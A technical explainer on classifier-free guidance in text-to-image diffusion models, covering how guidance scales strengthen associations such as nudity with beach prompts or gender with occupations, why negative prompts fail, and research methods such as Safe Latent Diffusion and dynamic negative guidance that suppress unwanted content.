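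None of these studies compared "not nude" with "wearing a coat". A fair test would request the same woman on a beach and in a library, with four versions of each prompt: "not nude", "wearing a coat", "fully clothed" and no mention of clothing. Coats are rare on beaches, so "wearing a coat" might work better in the library than on the beach. "In linen trousers and a long-sleeved shirt" would rule out nudity just as clearly and suit both places.

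## Classifier-free guidance and the associations it strengthens

A model can take "fully clothed" into account and still produce bare skin, because the rest of the prompt also affects the image. Almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, according to *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024). Guidance exaggerates the effect of the whole prompt. If the prompt asks for a fully clothed woman on a beach, guidance strengthens both the instruction and whatever the model associates with beaches, so a higher guidance scale can make her more or less likely to appear fully clothed.

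### The formula

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained one network to predict noise both with and without a label for the picture. Removing the label from 10% or 20% of the training examples worked about equally well, and removing it from half of them worked worse. In text-to-image models, where captions take the place of labels, the sampler combines the two predictions at each step:

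guided prediction = prediction with the empty prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with the empty prompt)

Suppose that for one of the numbers that make up the noisy picture, the network predicts noise of 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.24 with the beach prompt. A guidance scale of w = 0 gives 0.20 and ignores the prompt. With w = 1, the result is 0.24, the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With w = 7.5, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, far beyond either prediction. (Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, count from zero, so that their 0 is w = 1 here.)

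Developers use guidance because pictures look better with it. Ho and Salimans measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. For one of their models, FID was 7.27 at w = 1, 2.43 at w = 1.3 and 21.53 at w = 5. Over the same range, a score that is higher when a classifier can recognise the pictures easily rose from 82 to 421. Strong guidance therefore made each picture more typical of its category, but the pictures became less varied and their colours more saturated. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain from mild guidance, with FID improving from 9.62 to 2.27 at w = 1.5.

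Text-to-image models usually run at higher scales. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for a version of FLUX.2. Bradley and Nakkiran note that images made without guidance tend to be incoherent and to stray from the prompt, so an operator can't just switch it off.

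### The distribution that guidance aims at

The formula combines noise predictions, but it also describes which pictures the sampler should favour. Here p(x) is the probability of a picture x with the empty prompt (the unconditional prior), and p(x|c) is its probability with the prompt c. The derivation takes four steps.

1. A noise prediction contains information about probability. With its sign reversed and divided by the noise level, it approximates the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. In symbols, the score is ∇log p(x) for the empty prompt and ∇log p(x|c) for the prompt.

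2. Putting the scores into the formula gives

   guided score = ∇log p(x) + w × (∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)) = w∇log p(x|c) + (1 − w)∇log p(x)

3. Multiplying a logarithm by w is the same as raising the quantity inside it to the power w, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. The guided score is therefore the score of a distribution proportional to

   p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

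4. By Bayes's rule, p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c), where p(c|x) is the probability that the picture x has the caption c. Since p(c) is the same for every picture, it drops out, and the distribution is also proportional to

   p(x) · p(c|x)^w

The last form explains why the method is called classifier-free. An older method, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier to estimate p(c|x) and used it to steer the sampler. Ho and Salimans obtained the same information without training a separate classifier, by taking the difference between the network's two predictions.

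Another way to write the target is p(x|c) · [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w−1). The first factor is the distribution of pictures the model would generate for the prompt without guidance, and the second reweights each picture by how much more probable the prompt makes it. At w = 7.5, that ratio is raised to the power 6.5. Guidance therefore strengthens features that are distinctive of the prompt, but not features that are merely common. If 40% of all pictures and 40% of beach pictures contained clouds, and clouds were the only thing that varied, the target would still contain clouds 40% of the time at any scale.

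### A world with one variable

Imagine a world in which pictures differ only in whether they show nudity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of all pictures show it, compared with 6% of those for the prompt "a woman reading on a beach". The odds of nudity are then 2 to 98 (0.0204) overall and 6 to 94 (0.0638) for the prompt, so the prompt multiplies the odds by about 3.13. In the target distribution,

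odds of nudity at scale w = 0.0204 × 3.13^w

At w = 1, this gives the original 6%. At w = 3, the odds are 0.62 to 1, a probability of about 38%. At w = 7.5, the odds are about 106 to 1, or 99%, so a sampler that followed the target exactly would show nudity in nearly every picture, even though the model learned a rate of 6%.

The effect reverses for an attribute that is rarer with the prompt than overall. If library prompts produce nudity 0.5% of the time at w = 1, the target rate falls to 0.03% at w = 3 and to less than one in a million at w = 7.5. Guidance can reduce even an attribute that most of the prompt's pictures have. If 70% of all pictures showed a woman but only 60% of the pictures for some occupation did, guidance would lower the occupation's rate to 38% at w = 3 and 8% at w = 7.5.

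The same calculation shows when guidance helps an instruction. Suppose "fully clothed" divides the odds of nudity by some factor at w = 1. Guidance applies to the complete prompt, so it compares the odds of nudity for a beach prompt that includes "fully clothed" with the odds in pictures overall.

| Prompt | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6% | 38% | 99% |
| Beach, with an instruction that halves the odds | 3.1% | 7.2% | 37% |
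| Beach, with an instruction that divides the odds by ten | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.0003% |

Both instructions have more effect at higher scales. The weaker one halves the odds of nudity at w = 1 and divides them by 2^7.5, or about 181, at w = 7.5. But guidance also strengthens the association between beaches and nudity. With the weaker instruction, nudity is still more common than the 2% in pictures overall, so the failure rate rises from 3% at w = 1 to 37% at w = 7.5. An instruction that divides the odds by 3.13 at w = 1 exactly cancels the effect of the beach, and any stronger instruction becomes more reliable as w rises.

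If an association is strong enough, guidance can make even an instruction that usually works fail most of the time. In the earlier example with a default rate of 1 in 2, an instruction that divided the odds by ten still failed in 9% of pictures. If that was the rate at w = 1 and nudity appeared in 2% of pictures overall, the target rate would be 71% at w = 3 and more than 99.9% at w = 7.5. A user who responded to the failures by raising the guidance scale, to make the model follow the prompt more closely, would make them more frequent.

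### Why many variables change the result

Real pictures differ in many ways, and guidance reweights each picture as a whole. It makes nudity more common only if nude pictures are among the best matches for the prompt, and the rates of 2% and 6% don't show whether they are.

Suppose again that 2% of all pictures show nudity, and that each of these has a 30% chance of a beach caption. Among the clothed pictures, the 5% that look unmistakably like beaches have a 90% chance of such a caption, and the rest have a 5% chance. About 6% of the pictures with beach captions then show nudity, as before. But the unmistakable beaches, where everyone is clothed, now match the caption best, so a high power of p(c|x) strongly favours them. The target rate of nudity falls to 1.5% at w = 3 and to 0.01% at w = 7.5.

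The association between beaches and nudity is equally strong in both invented worlds, but guidance strengthens it in one and weakens it in the other. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the change in a group's share depends on how the average of p(c|x)^w among pictures of that group compares with the average among the others. An audit that only counted nudity in captioned beach pictures could not predict whether guidance would strengthen or weaken the association.

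### Why samplers miss the target

Guided sampling also does not draw exactly from the target distribution. A correct sampler would need the score of a noisy version of the target at each noise level of the generation process. The formula instead combines the scores of the noisy versions of p(x) and p(x|c). *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) explains that reweighting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first.

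Bradley and Nakkiran calculated the difference exactly for a simple case in which each "picture" is a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 2 for the empty prompt and 1 for the prompt. They compared two common samplers, DDPM, which adds some fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none. Their formulas give these variances:

| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
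|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| DDPM | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| DDIM | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

When guidance adds no exaggeration, both samplers match the target distribution. At w = 7.5, both give less varied results than the target, and DDIM's variance is about a twentieth of the target's. The choice of sampler can therefore change how much guidance narrows the output, even with the same model, prompt and guidance scale.

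Chidambaram and colleagues studied two categories that do not overlap. In this case p(c|x) is 1 for every example in the chosen category, so the target distribution stays the same however high w is. They proved that strong guidance still moves samples towards the edge of the category farthest from the other one. A sampler can therefore exaggerate a feature even where the target formula predicts no change. They also proved that, in some cases, even a small error in the network's predictions can move strongly guided samples outside the range of the data, which would explain the distorted pictures produced at very high scales.

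*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes a similar push in classifier guidance, away from the region where the classifier is uncertain. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also found the mismatch with the target, at every guidance strength, in an example for models that hide and restore discrete pieces of data rather than adding continuous noise.

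The target formula still gives the right general direction. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves, without assuming a particular shape for the data, that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), so poor matches for the prompt become rarer overall. Because this average covers all samples, it does not show how guidance affects any one attribute.

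Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact solution for a case with several kinds of picture per prompt. They represented the pictures for a prompt as several clusters around a common centre, and the pictures for the empty prompt as one broad cluster, because models produce much poorer pictures without a prompt. In their solution, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, which exaggerates the cluster's features. It also shifts the samples towards the one picture that the sampler would produce if the starting noise were zero, though this concentration has a limit. They report both effects in large pretrained image models.

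If sunbathers and clothed readers were two such clusters for a beach prompt, guidance would exaggerate both. At high guidance scales, the cluster closer to the zero-noise picture would appear more often, and that could be the clothed readers.

### Experiments that vary the guidance scale

Most experiments on guidance and associations have measured gender. Kim and colleagues began with a simpler test, using handwritten digits coloured red or green. The share coloured red ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit, and was 50% across the whole training set. At w = 1, each digit's red share in the generated images was within 2 percentage points of its share in the training data. As w increased, the shares for different digits moved further apart, with about two-thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest scales tested. Guidance made no difference at a red share of 45%, close to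 the 50% that the one-variable calculation predicts.

They then repeated the test with classifier guidance, using two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and one on digits with the colour shares reversed. The same diffusion model shifted in opposite directions depending on the classifier, which is good evidence that guidance caused the shift.

To test text-to-image models, Kim and colleagues used prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse" for 33 occupations, with five guidance scales and 100 images for each of three random seeds. They used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in the images. In FLUX.2, with the guidance scale w between 1 and 5, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women averaged 15.9 percentage points.

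Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. On their fitted curves, the share of women stayed the same if it started at 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 or 63% in FLUX.2. A prompt that gave 55% women at the lowest scale would therefore tend to give fewer at the highest, so the direction of the change did not depend simply on which gender was in the majority. Different wordings for the same occupation could also start on opposite sides of these thresholds.

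The one-variable calculation predicts such a result if the models draw women in just over 60% of their pictures of people when the prompt is empty. Kim and colleagues inferred this baseline from the crossing points. They tested the inference by shifting the encoding of the empty prompt towards "male", and the crossing points moved to 52% and 50%. Changing the baseline changed which associations guidance strengthened, even though the prompt and the model stayed the same. A negative prompt also changes this baseline. Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, chooses a shift for each prompt to keep the shares steady, and it reduced the average variation in FLUX.2 from 15.9 to 8.4 points.

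These changes are large, but smaller than the one-variable calculation suggests. With 63% women overall, an occupation should fall from 50% women at w = 1 to about 11% at w = 5. Among the FLUX.2 prompts for male-majority occupations where guidance increased the share of men, the average increase was 18.2 points. The comparison is rough because some occupations were already almost entirely male at w = 1 and had little room to change.

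The pattern is less regular with more than two groups. When Kim and colleagues measured race in images from Stable Diffusion 3, the largest group's share grew for some occupations, but for singers and scientists it shrank and a smaller group's share grew.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on small datasets with a known bias, including one of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Stronger guidance made the generated pictures follow these patterns more often. The bias was weaker than in the training data at low guidance scales with few sampling steps, and stronger at high scales. Other settings also affected the bias. When the team varied only the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men among the lawyers it generated ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%.

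Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found steadier results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tested three prompts at scales up to 20 and used CLIP to score how masculine the people looked. Lawyers scored consistently high, librarians consistently low, and scientists near the middle, so guidance evidently does not drive every attribute to an extreme. The librarian and scientist prompts were also long and detailed, and included features such as bookshelves for the librarian and a lab coat and goggles for the scientist, which gave guidance many other features to strengthen.

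Detailed prompts may also explain why Seshadri and colleagues found so little amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they used LAION captions as prompts. They used a single guidance scale, so we cannot tell from their results what the model learned and what guidance added. A default rate describes a model at a particular guidance scale, and only the rate at w = 1 is a fairly direct measure of what the model learned.

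None of these experiments measured nudity, clothing or visible skin, so the claim that guidance makes sexualized pictures more common is an inference from the formula and from the results for gender and colour. The claim is plausible for prompts that the model associates with bare skin more strongly than it associates pictures in general with bare skin, but the second invented world shows how it could be wrong even for those prompts.

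A direct test would be to generate pictures of the woman on the beach and the woman in the library at several scales from w = 1 to w = 10, with and without "fully clothed" in the prompt, and count how many show nudity. The test should also count nudity in pictures from the empty prompt, since that rate is the baseline in the one-variable calculation. If nudity in the beach pictures became more common as w rose when the prompt included "fully clothed", guidance would be strengthening the association more than the instruction. The lowest scales would be the hardest to judge. Kim and colleagues left them out for some models because the pictures were poor, although most of the change in their digit test happened at those scales.

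### Partial and built-in guidance

A sampler can vary the guidance scale w as it runs. In limited-interval guidance, it strengthens the prompt's influence only at certain noise levels and uses w = 1 at the rest. Values above 1 often reduce diversity and oversaturate colours, so *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) develops theory for choosing how the scale should vary.

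The effect of such a schedule on an association probably depends on when during sampling the attribute is determined. In Roos and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, adding fresh noise partway through sampling changed the bias, but adding it at the very beginning or very end made almost no difference. If the early steps determine whether a woman is clothed, removing guidance from the last steps would do little to change that.

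Some fast models have guidance built in through guidance distillation, in which developers train them to reproduce in one pass what a larger or slower model predicts with guidance. These models make the exaggerated predictions even when run without an empty prompt. To measure how much guidance contributed to such a model's default rates, a tester would need to run the model it was trained to reproduce at w = 1.

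## Negative prompts and why they fail

A negative prompt excludes something without relying on the model to handle the word "no" correctly. If the travel publisher types "nudity" into the negative-prompt field, the guidance formula negates it by subtraction. But the result also depends on how strongly the model associates the rest of the prompt with nudity.

### One change to the formula

The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in both places where it occurs in the guidance formula:

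guided prediction = prediction with the negative prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with the negative prompt)

In the earlier example, the network predicted noise of 0.24 with the beach prompt, and ordinary guidance at w = 7.5 raised this to 0.50. If the negative prompt is "nudity" and the network predicts 0.30 for it, the guided prediction is 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.24 − 0.30) = −0.15, which is much further from 0.30 than the original 0.24. At w = 1 the negative prompt's prediction cancels out and the result is 0.24, so a negative prompt has no effect without guidance.

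The target distribution changes in the same way. With c for the prompt and n for the negative prompt, it is proportional to

p(x|c)^w · p(x|n)^(1−w)

When w is above 1, the second exponent is negative, so pictures that are likely under the negative prompt become less likely. In the invented world where pictures differ only in whether they show nudity, this gives

odds of nudity at scale w = odds with the negative prompt × (odds with the prompt ÷ odds with the negative prompt)^w

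where the odds on the right are those at w = 1. Suppose that 90% of the pictures for the prompt "nudity" show it, which makes the odds 9 to 1. As before, 2% of pictures for the empty prompt show nudity.

| Nudity with the prompt at w = 1 | Empty prompt, w = 7.5 | Negative prompt "nudity", w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 99% | practically 0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | less than one in a million |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 2% |
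| 85% | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99.96% |

For the beach prompt, whose rate is 6%, the negative prompt turns near-certain nudity into almost none. It still works well at 80%, but the effect disappears quickly above that. At 90%, the prompt and the negative prompt produce nudity equally often, so guidance has no difference to amplify. At 95%, the prompt produces nudity more often than the negative prompt does, so steering away from the negative prompt makes nudity more common than it was at w = 1.

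The comparison between the two prompts therefore matters more than the default rate alone. A negative prompt can fail against a weak association if the model has barely learned what the negative prompt means. Suppose a developer has filtered the training data so heavily that the prompt "nudity" produces nudity in only 4% of pictures, while the beach prompt still produces it in 6%. With "nudity" as the negative prompt, about half the beach pictures would show nudity at w = 7.5. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data for a similar reason, since a model can only steer away from what it has learned.

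### Guidance collapse

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt come close together. The guided prediction differs from the negative prompt's prediction by w times the gap between the two, so the push away from the unwanted thing shrinks with the gap. If the gap reaches zero, the sampler follows the negative prompt and draws what it was supposed to avoid. The paper calls this guidance collapse. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (Desai and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes a related limit. If the pictures that fit the prompt fit the negative prompt equally well, sampling loses all sensitivity to the prompt.

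Complete collapse is unlikely for the woman on the beach, because "a woman reading on a beach" and "nudity" lead to different predictions for the sand, the sea and the book. But the predictions could still agree about her skin, and then the difference between them would not steer the image away from nudity. Jain and colleagues measured this difference over the whole picture and found it was smaller for prompts written to get around a negative prompt than for harmless ones. Their measurements don't show how often harmless prompts cause this partial collapse.

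Their repair starts from the empty prompt again and uses the negative prompt only in the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with the empty prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with the negative prompt)

If the two predictions coincide, the sampler now falls back on the empty prompt. In the invented world, the 90% case falls to 2%, which is the rate across all pictures, and the 85% case falls to less than 0.1%. The 95% case falls only to about 85%, because the difference between the predictions still points towards nudity. In a complete collapse, the picture would also stop following the user's prompt, which may be acceptable to an operator who mainly wants to avoid nudity. Jain and colleagues add a step that deliberately triggers this fallback when the predictions are already close and has little effect otherwise.

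The formula is not new. Desai and Vasconcelos consider it the better grounded of the two, but report that practitioners get similar results by replacing the empty prompt with the negative prompt and using a slightly different guidance scale. That version became the default because it needs two predictions per step instead of three. The starting point makes little difference when the gap is large, so ordinary use would rarely expose the weakness.

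Choosing the words for a negative prompt is also difficult. Desai and Vasconcelos show that the negative prompt "flying" helped keep an airplane on the runway for one random starting point but not for another. To find out what Stable Diffusion treats as the opposite of a prompt, they left the main field empty and put the prompt in the negative field. For a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, this produced a house with a garden. When they used a description of the house as the negative prompt for the original request, the woman's badly drawn hands and ring improved. They were trying to improve pictures, not exclude particular things, but the example suggests that the most effective negative prompt may be one that no person would think of.

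### Why negative prompts act late

The target distribution describes finished pictures. Ban and colleagues studied how a negative prompt acts while the model is generating the picture, and found failures that the toy world can't explain.

At each step, the network makes the two predictions independently from the same noisy picture and combines them only by subtraction. The prediction for "glasses" therefore contains no information about where the other prompt is placing a woman's face until the face is visible in the noise. In one example, the word "glasses" was linked to the right place in the first four steps when it was in the main prompt, but only at step 8 when it was in the negative prompt.

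To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues compared the cross-attention for the negative word with that for the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "glasses" with "woman". They averaged over ten pairs of prompts and ten random starting points, with 30 steps per picture. For nouns, the negative prompt's relative strength peaked at step 5. For adjectives, it levelled off around step 10, because a word like "rusty" can only apply after the object it describes, such as a coin, has appeared in the picture.

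One proposed explanation is that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling it. The negative prediction starts to form the same object in the same place as the main prediction, and subtracting it removes the object. If this happens too late, the object is already nearly complete and only its details change. In one pair of examples, a potted plant disappeared when the negative prompt's attention reached it between steps 4 and 7, but another survived when the attention reached it at step 8. These examples fit the explanation, but they don't show how often negative prompts fail for this reason.

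A negative prompt can create the object it names if it is used only in the early steps of generation. Ban and colleagues took a prompt that produced a person without glasses and used "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps only. The finished picture contained glasses. Keeping the negative prompt on longer suppressed the object.

They explain the result with two effects:

- **Inducing effect.** Subtracting the pattern of an object from a plain background leaves an imprint with the same outline. The network then interprets the outline as the beginning of an object, and its prediction for the main prompt shifts towards that object. In a test with five pairs of prompts and ten random starting points each, this shift was larger with the negative prompt than without it.
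- **Momentum effect.** Predictions at consecutive steps point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. When the negative prompt stops, the push towards the object therefore continues, but nothing cancels it any more.

The evidence for the inducing effect is more direct than the evidence for momentum. Consecutive noisy images differ only slightly, so the model's predictions for them should be similar even without momentum.

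Ban and colleagues' solution is to apply the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. A negative prompt that started at step 1 needed about ten steps to remove an object, while one that started at step 6 needed about four. Starting after step 11 was too late to remove it. The delay also preserves the image's layout, which forms in the early steps before the negative prompt is applied.

### How often negative prompts succeed

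To test the repair on a larger scale, Ban and colleagues generated pictures from 1,000 captions in each of six datasets, with five random starting points per caption. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, identified objects in the pictures. The researchers then regenerated the pictures with an object in the negative prompt.

When GPT-4V judged the results, using the negative prompt at every step removed the object 63% of the time, and using it only in the middle steps removed it 54% of the time. Human judges put the figures at 80% and 65%. (The caption to these results lists the two methods in the opposite order, but only the order given here fits the ratio that Ban and colleagues report.) Images made using the negative prompt only in the middle steps stayed closer to the originals in 83% of GPT-4V's comparisons. This method therefore preserves more of the picture but fails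 to remove the object more often, which suits someone retouching an image better than an operator enforcing a rule.

Even when applied at every step, the negative prompt failed in a fifth to more than a third of cases. Some of the captions used as main prompts probably named the object that the negative prompt was meant to exclude.

The same conflict affects negative prompts. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple (2024) show that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drew pink elephants, gorillas and white bears despite negative prompts that named them. One main prompt described a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate and added that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere", while the negative prompt was "A pink elephant".

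Few photographs of bananas contain pink elephants, so an association between the two can't be the cause. The elephant most likely came from the main prompt, where the model treated the negated phrase much like a request. The model would then predict an elephant from both the prompt and the negative prompt, leaving little difference for guidance to amplify. The team did not report how often this happened. Their main experiments used a version of SDXL that generates an image in four steps. If the SDXL examples came from that version, its poor compatibility with guidance may have contributed.

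A simple check would be to delete the sentence about the elephant and keep the negative prompt. If the elephants disappeared, as seems likely, that would be a reason to name the unwanted thing only in the negative field.

Rodríguez and colleagues instead changed the model's internal values, or activations, during generation. They recorded these values for 2,048 captions with and without a phrase that added the animal to the scene, and calculated a simple adjustment from one set to the other. The adjustment removed the animals in many of their examples. But a white bear or a gorilla still appeared in some FLUX pictures, and at full strength the method sometimes changed the rest of the scene.

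Guo and Du built a harder test, NegGenBench, in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the object in the main prompt, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A language model wrote 200 pairs of prompts, and each method generated two pictures per pair. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, judged whether the main object was present, whether the excluded part was absent, and how good the picture looked.

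A 28-step model using ordinary guidance with a negative prompt left out the excluded part in 30.0% of pictures. A faster version without a negative prompt left it out in 19.5%, partly because some main prompts included words such as "empty" that implied the absence. Because the figures come from different versions of the model, the gap between them is only a rough estimate of the negative prompt's effect.

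The low score matches what the toy world would predict. Nearly all pictures of bicycles show wheels, as do nearly all pictures for the prompt "wheels", so the two predictions agree about the wheels, which are the part to be removed. Ban and colleagues' higher rates for everyday objects are consistent with this explanation. However, the two studies used different models and judges, and neither isolated the effect of the association's strength.

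Guo and Du also tried the same exclusions in other systems. Qwen-Image avoided the excluded part in 19.0% of pictures with a negative prompt, compared with 10.0% with a negation in the main prompt. GPT-4o has no negative-prompt field, but it succeeded in 70.5% of pictures when the prompt ended with "but with no" and the name of the part. Google's first Nano Banana model reached 49.8%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models. Good results evidently don't require a negative-prompt field, although a step that rewrites the prompt may have helped GPT-4o.

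### Adjusting the strength to the picture

A standard negative prompt uses the same guidance scale at every step and in every part of the image, whether or not the unwanted content is there. Several fixes make the guidance depend on what is forming in the image.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues developed, uses three predictions: one for the empty prompt, one for the user's prompt and one for a list of unwanted subjects, including "nudity" and "violence". It then calculates

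guided prediction = prediction with the empty prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with the empty prompt − safety correction)

The safety correction points from the empty prompt towards the unwanted subjects, so subtracting it moves the picture away from them. The method sets the correction's strength separately for each number in the noisy picture. The correction is zero where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted subjects by more than a chosen threshold. Elsewhere, it is stronger the further apart the two predictions are, up to a cap.

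The correction normally starts after several warm-up steps, so the layout can form first. It also builds up in places that repeatedly need correcting. Users can still write their own negative prompts, because the safety list is a separate term in the formula.

Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on I2P, their collection of prompts that often produce inappropriate pictures. They compared these settings with the same list of subjects used as a plain negative prompt:

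| Method | All I2P images flagged | Images flagged for prompts in the sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 39% | 35% |
| Plain negative prompt | 18% | 12% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% | 23% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% | 14% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% | 9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9% | 6% |

The plain negative prompt did better overall than the weak and medium settings, but those settings are designed to change less of the picture. For prompts in the sexual category, the negative prompt cut the odds of a flagged image to about a quarter, and the maximum setting cut them to about an eighth. Schramowski and colleagues believe that most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting were harmless, so the true reductions are probably larger.

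The settings also replaced nudity with different clothing. The medium setting tended to produce bikinis, while the strong and maximum settings produced more fabric, as in a dress. A bikini satisfies a rule against nudity but not the publisher's requirement of ordinary clothes, so an operator also has to check what the figures are wearing.

The strong setting also worked against one of the strongest associations measured in Stable Diffusion. For "japanese body", the share of pictures with nudity fell from over 75% to 12%, compared with an average fall from 35% to about 9% across 50 countries. This is consistent with the toy world, where even a plain negative prompt still works at a default rate of 75%. But countries with higher rates before the correction still tended to have higher rates afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

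The loss in quality was modest. FID, for which lower is better, rose from 14.43 without the method to 18.76 at the maximum setting. In a study of ordinary prompts, people judged the corrected pictures at least as good as the originals in about 63% of cases. That figure includes ties, so it suggests that people saw little or no loss rather than an improvement.

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, derived the strength from probability instead of choosing it by trial and error. They argue that a constant scale gets the pattern backwards. It can push hard on a picture that has nothing to do with the unwanted thing, and too little on one that is about to show it. The goal should be to keep each picture in proportion to the probability that it does *not* contain the unwanted thing. This leads to a scale that changes during sampling:

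strength = base strength × P / (1 − P)

where P is the current probability that the unwanted thing is forming. At P = 1%, the strength is about a hundredth of the base. It equals the base at P = 50% and is nine times the base at P = 90%.

The method estimates P without a separate classifier. It starts from a low value and checks after every step whether the new noisy picture is closer to what the network predicted with the negative prompt or without it. P rises if the negative prompt gave the better prediction and falls sharply if it gave a much worse one, which turns off the guidance.

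Koulischer and colleagues tested dynamic guidance on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The task was to remove one category and keep the others in equal proportion. At settings that let through very few forbidden pictures, dynamic guidance distorted the remaining categories less than either a constant negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion.

The Stable Diffusion test was much smaller and used five prompts for scenes that usually include an object the prompt doesn't mention. For "English breakfast", both the constant and the dynamic method could remove the egg. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, the constant method altered the picture, including a tea cup, while the dynamic method left it almost unchanged. These prompts are good examples of associations, but Koulischer and colleagues did not use a detector to count how often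 the objects disappeared. The results support the claim that dynamic guidance causes fewer unwanted changes, but not that it is better at removing objects.

The formula is too sensitive to errors in P when P is near 1. The strength is 49 times the base at P = 98% and 99 times at 99%, so an error of one percentage point can double it. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) identifies this sensitivity and proposes a version that calibrates the strength to the evidence.

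Another approach generates many pictures together and compares them. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explicitly defines the distribution of acceptable pictures, trains a small classifier during generation, and uses it to resample the unfinished pictures. In theory, the results approach the intended distribution as computation increases. In tests, adding the classifier and resampling to existing methods improved the balance between avoiding unwanted content and maintaining image quality.

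The words of a negative prompt can also change during generation. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to identify what the unfinished picture showed after each step. If a cat appeared in a picture of "a new type of pet", for example, they added "cat" to the negative prompt for the remaining steps. This worked better than using a fixed list or starting with the full list accumulated for the same picture. The second comparison agrees with Ban and colleagues' finding that timing matters. Golan and colleagues measured novelty, so their results don't show how reliably the method would enforce a ban on bare skin.

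### Negative prompts in models that do not run guidance

Fast models such as FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo normally run without guidance and work badly when it is forced on them. Guo and Du asked the Turbo model for a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with "lake" as the negative prompt and a guidance scale of 2.8. The lake remained and the trees became heavily oversaturated. With so few steps, the predictions for the positive and negative prompts may diverge before they can cancel each other, and the result can look like a mixture of both prompts.

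The alternatives act inside the attention layers, which compare each region of the picture with a "key" for every word and add the word's "value", its content, to that region in proportion to how well they match. NASA calculates the output separately for the prompt and the negative prompt, then subtracts a fixed fraction of the second from the first. NAG exaggerates the difference between the two outputs, much as guidance does with predictions, but then limits the size of the change and blends it with the original. Both methods use the same strength throughout the picture.

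Guo and Du's value sign flip puts the words of the positive and negative prompts into one attention calculation. It reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values but leaves its keys unchanged. A region that is beginning to look like an umbrella strongly matches the key for "umbrella", so it receives more of the reversed value. A region of empty street matches the key weakly and changes little. The strength of the negative prompt's effect therefore varies by region, layer and step. In one example, the attention to "umbrella" was strongest above people's heads at steps 4 and 5, where umbrellas would otherwise have appeared.

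In models where words and image regions share the same attention layers, the reversed values could also distort the main prompt. Guo and Du prevent this by adding a second copy of the negative prompt. Only the image can receive the reversed values from this copy. Generating an image took 3.0 seconds with the method and 2.1 without it, whereas ordinary guidance would have doubled the time.

They tested two versions on NegGenBench, one tuned for quality and one for avoidance:

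| Method | Excluded part absent | Main prompt followed | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary guidance (28 steps) | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| NAG | 0.220 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for avoidance | 0.320 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
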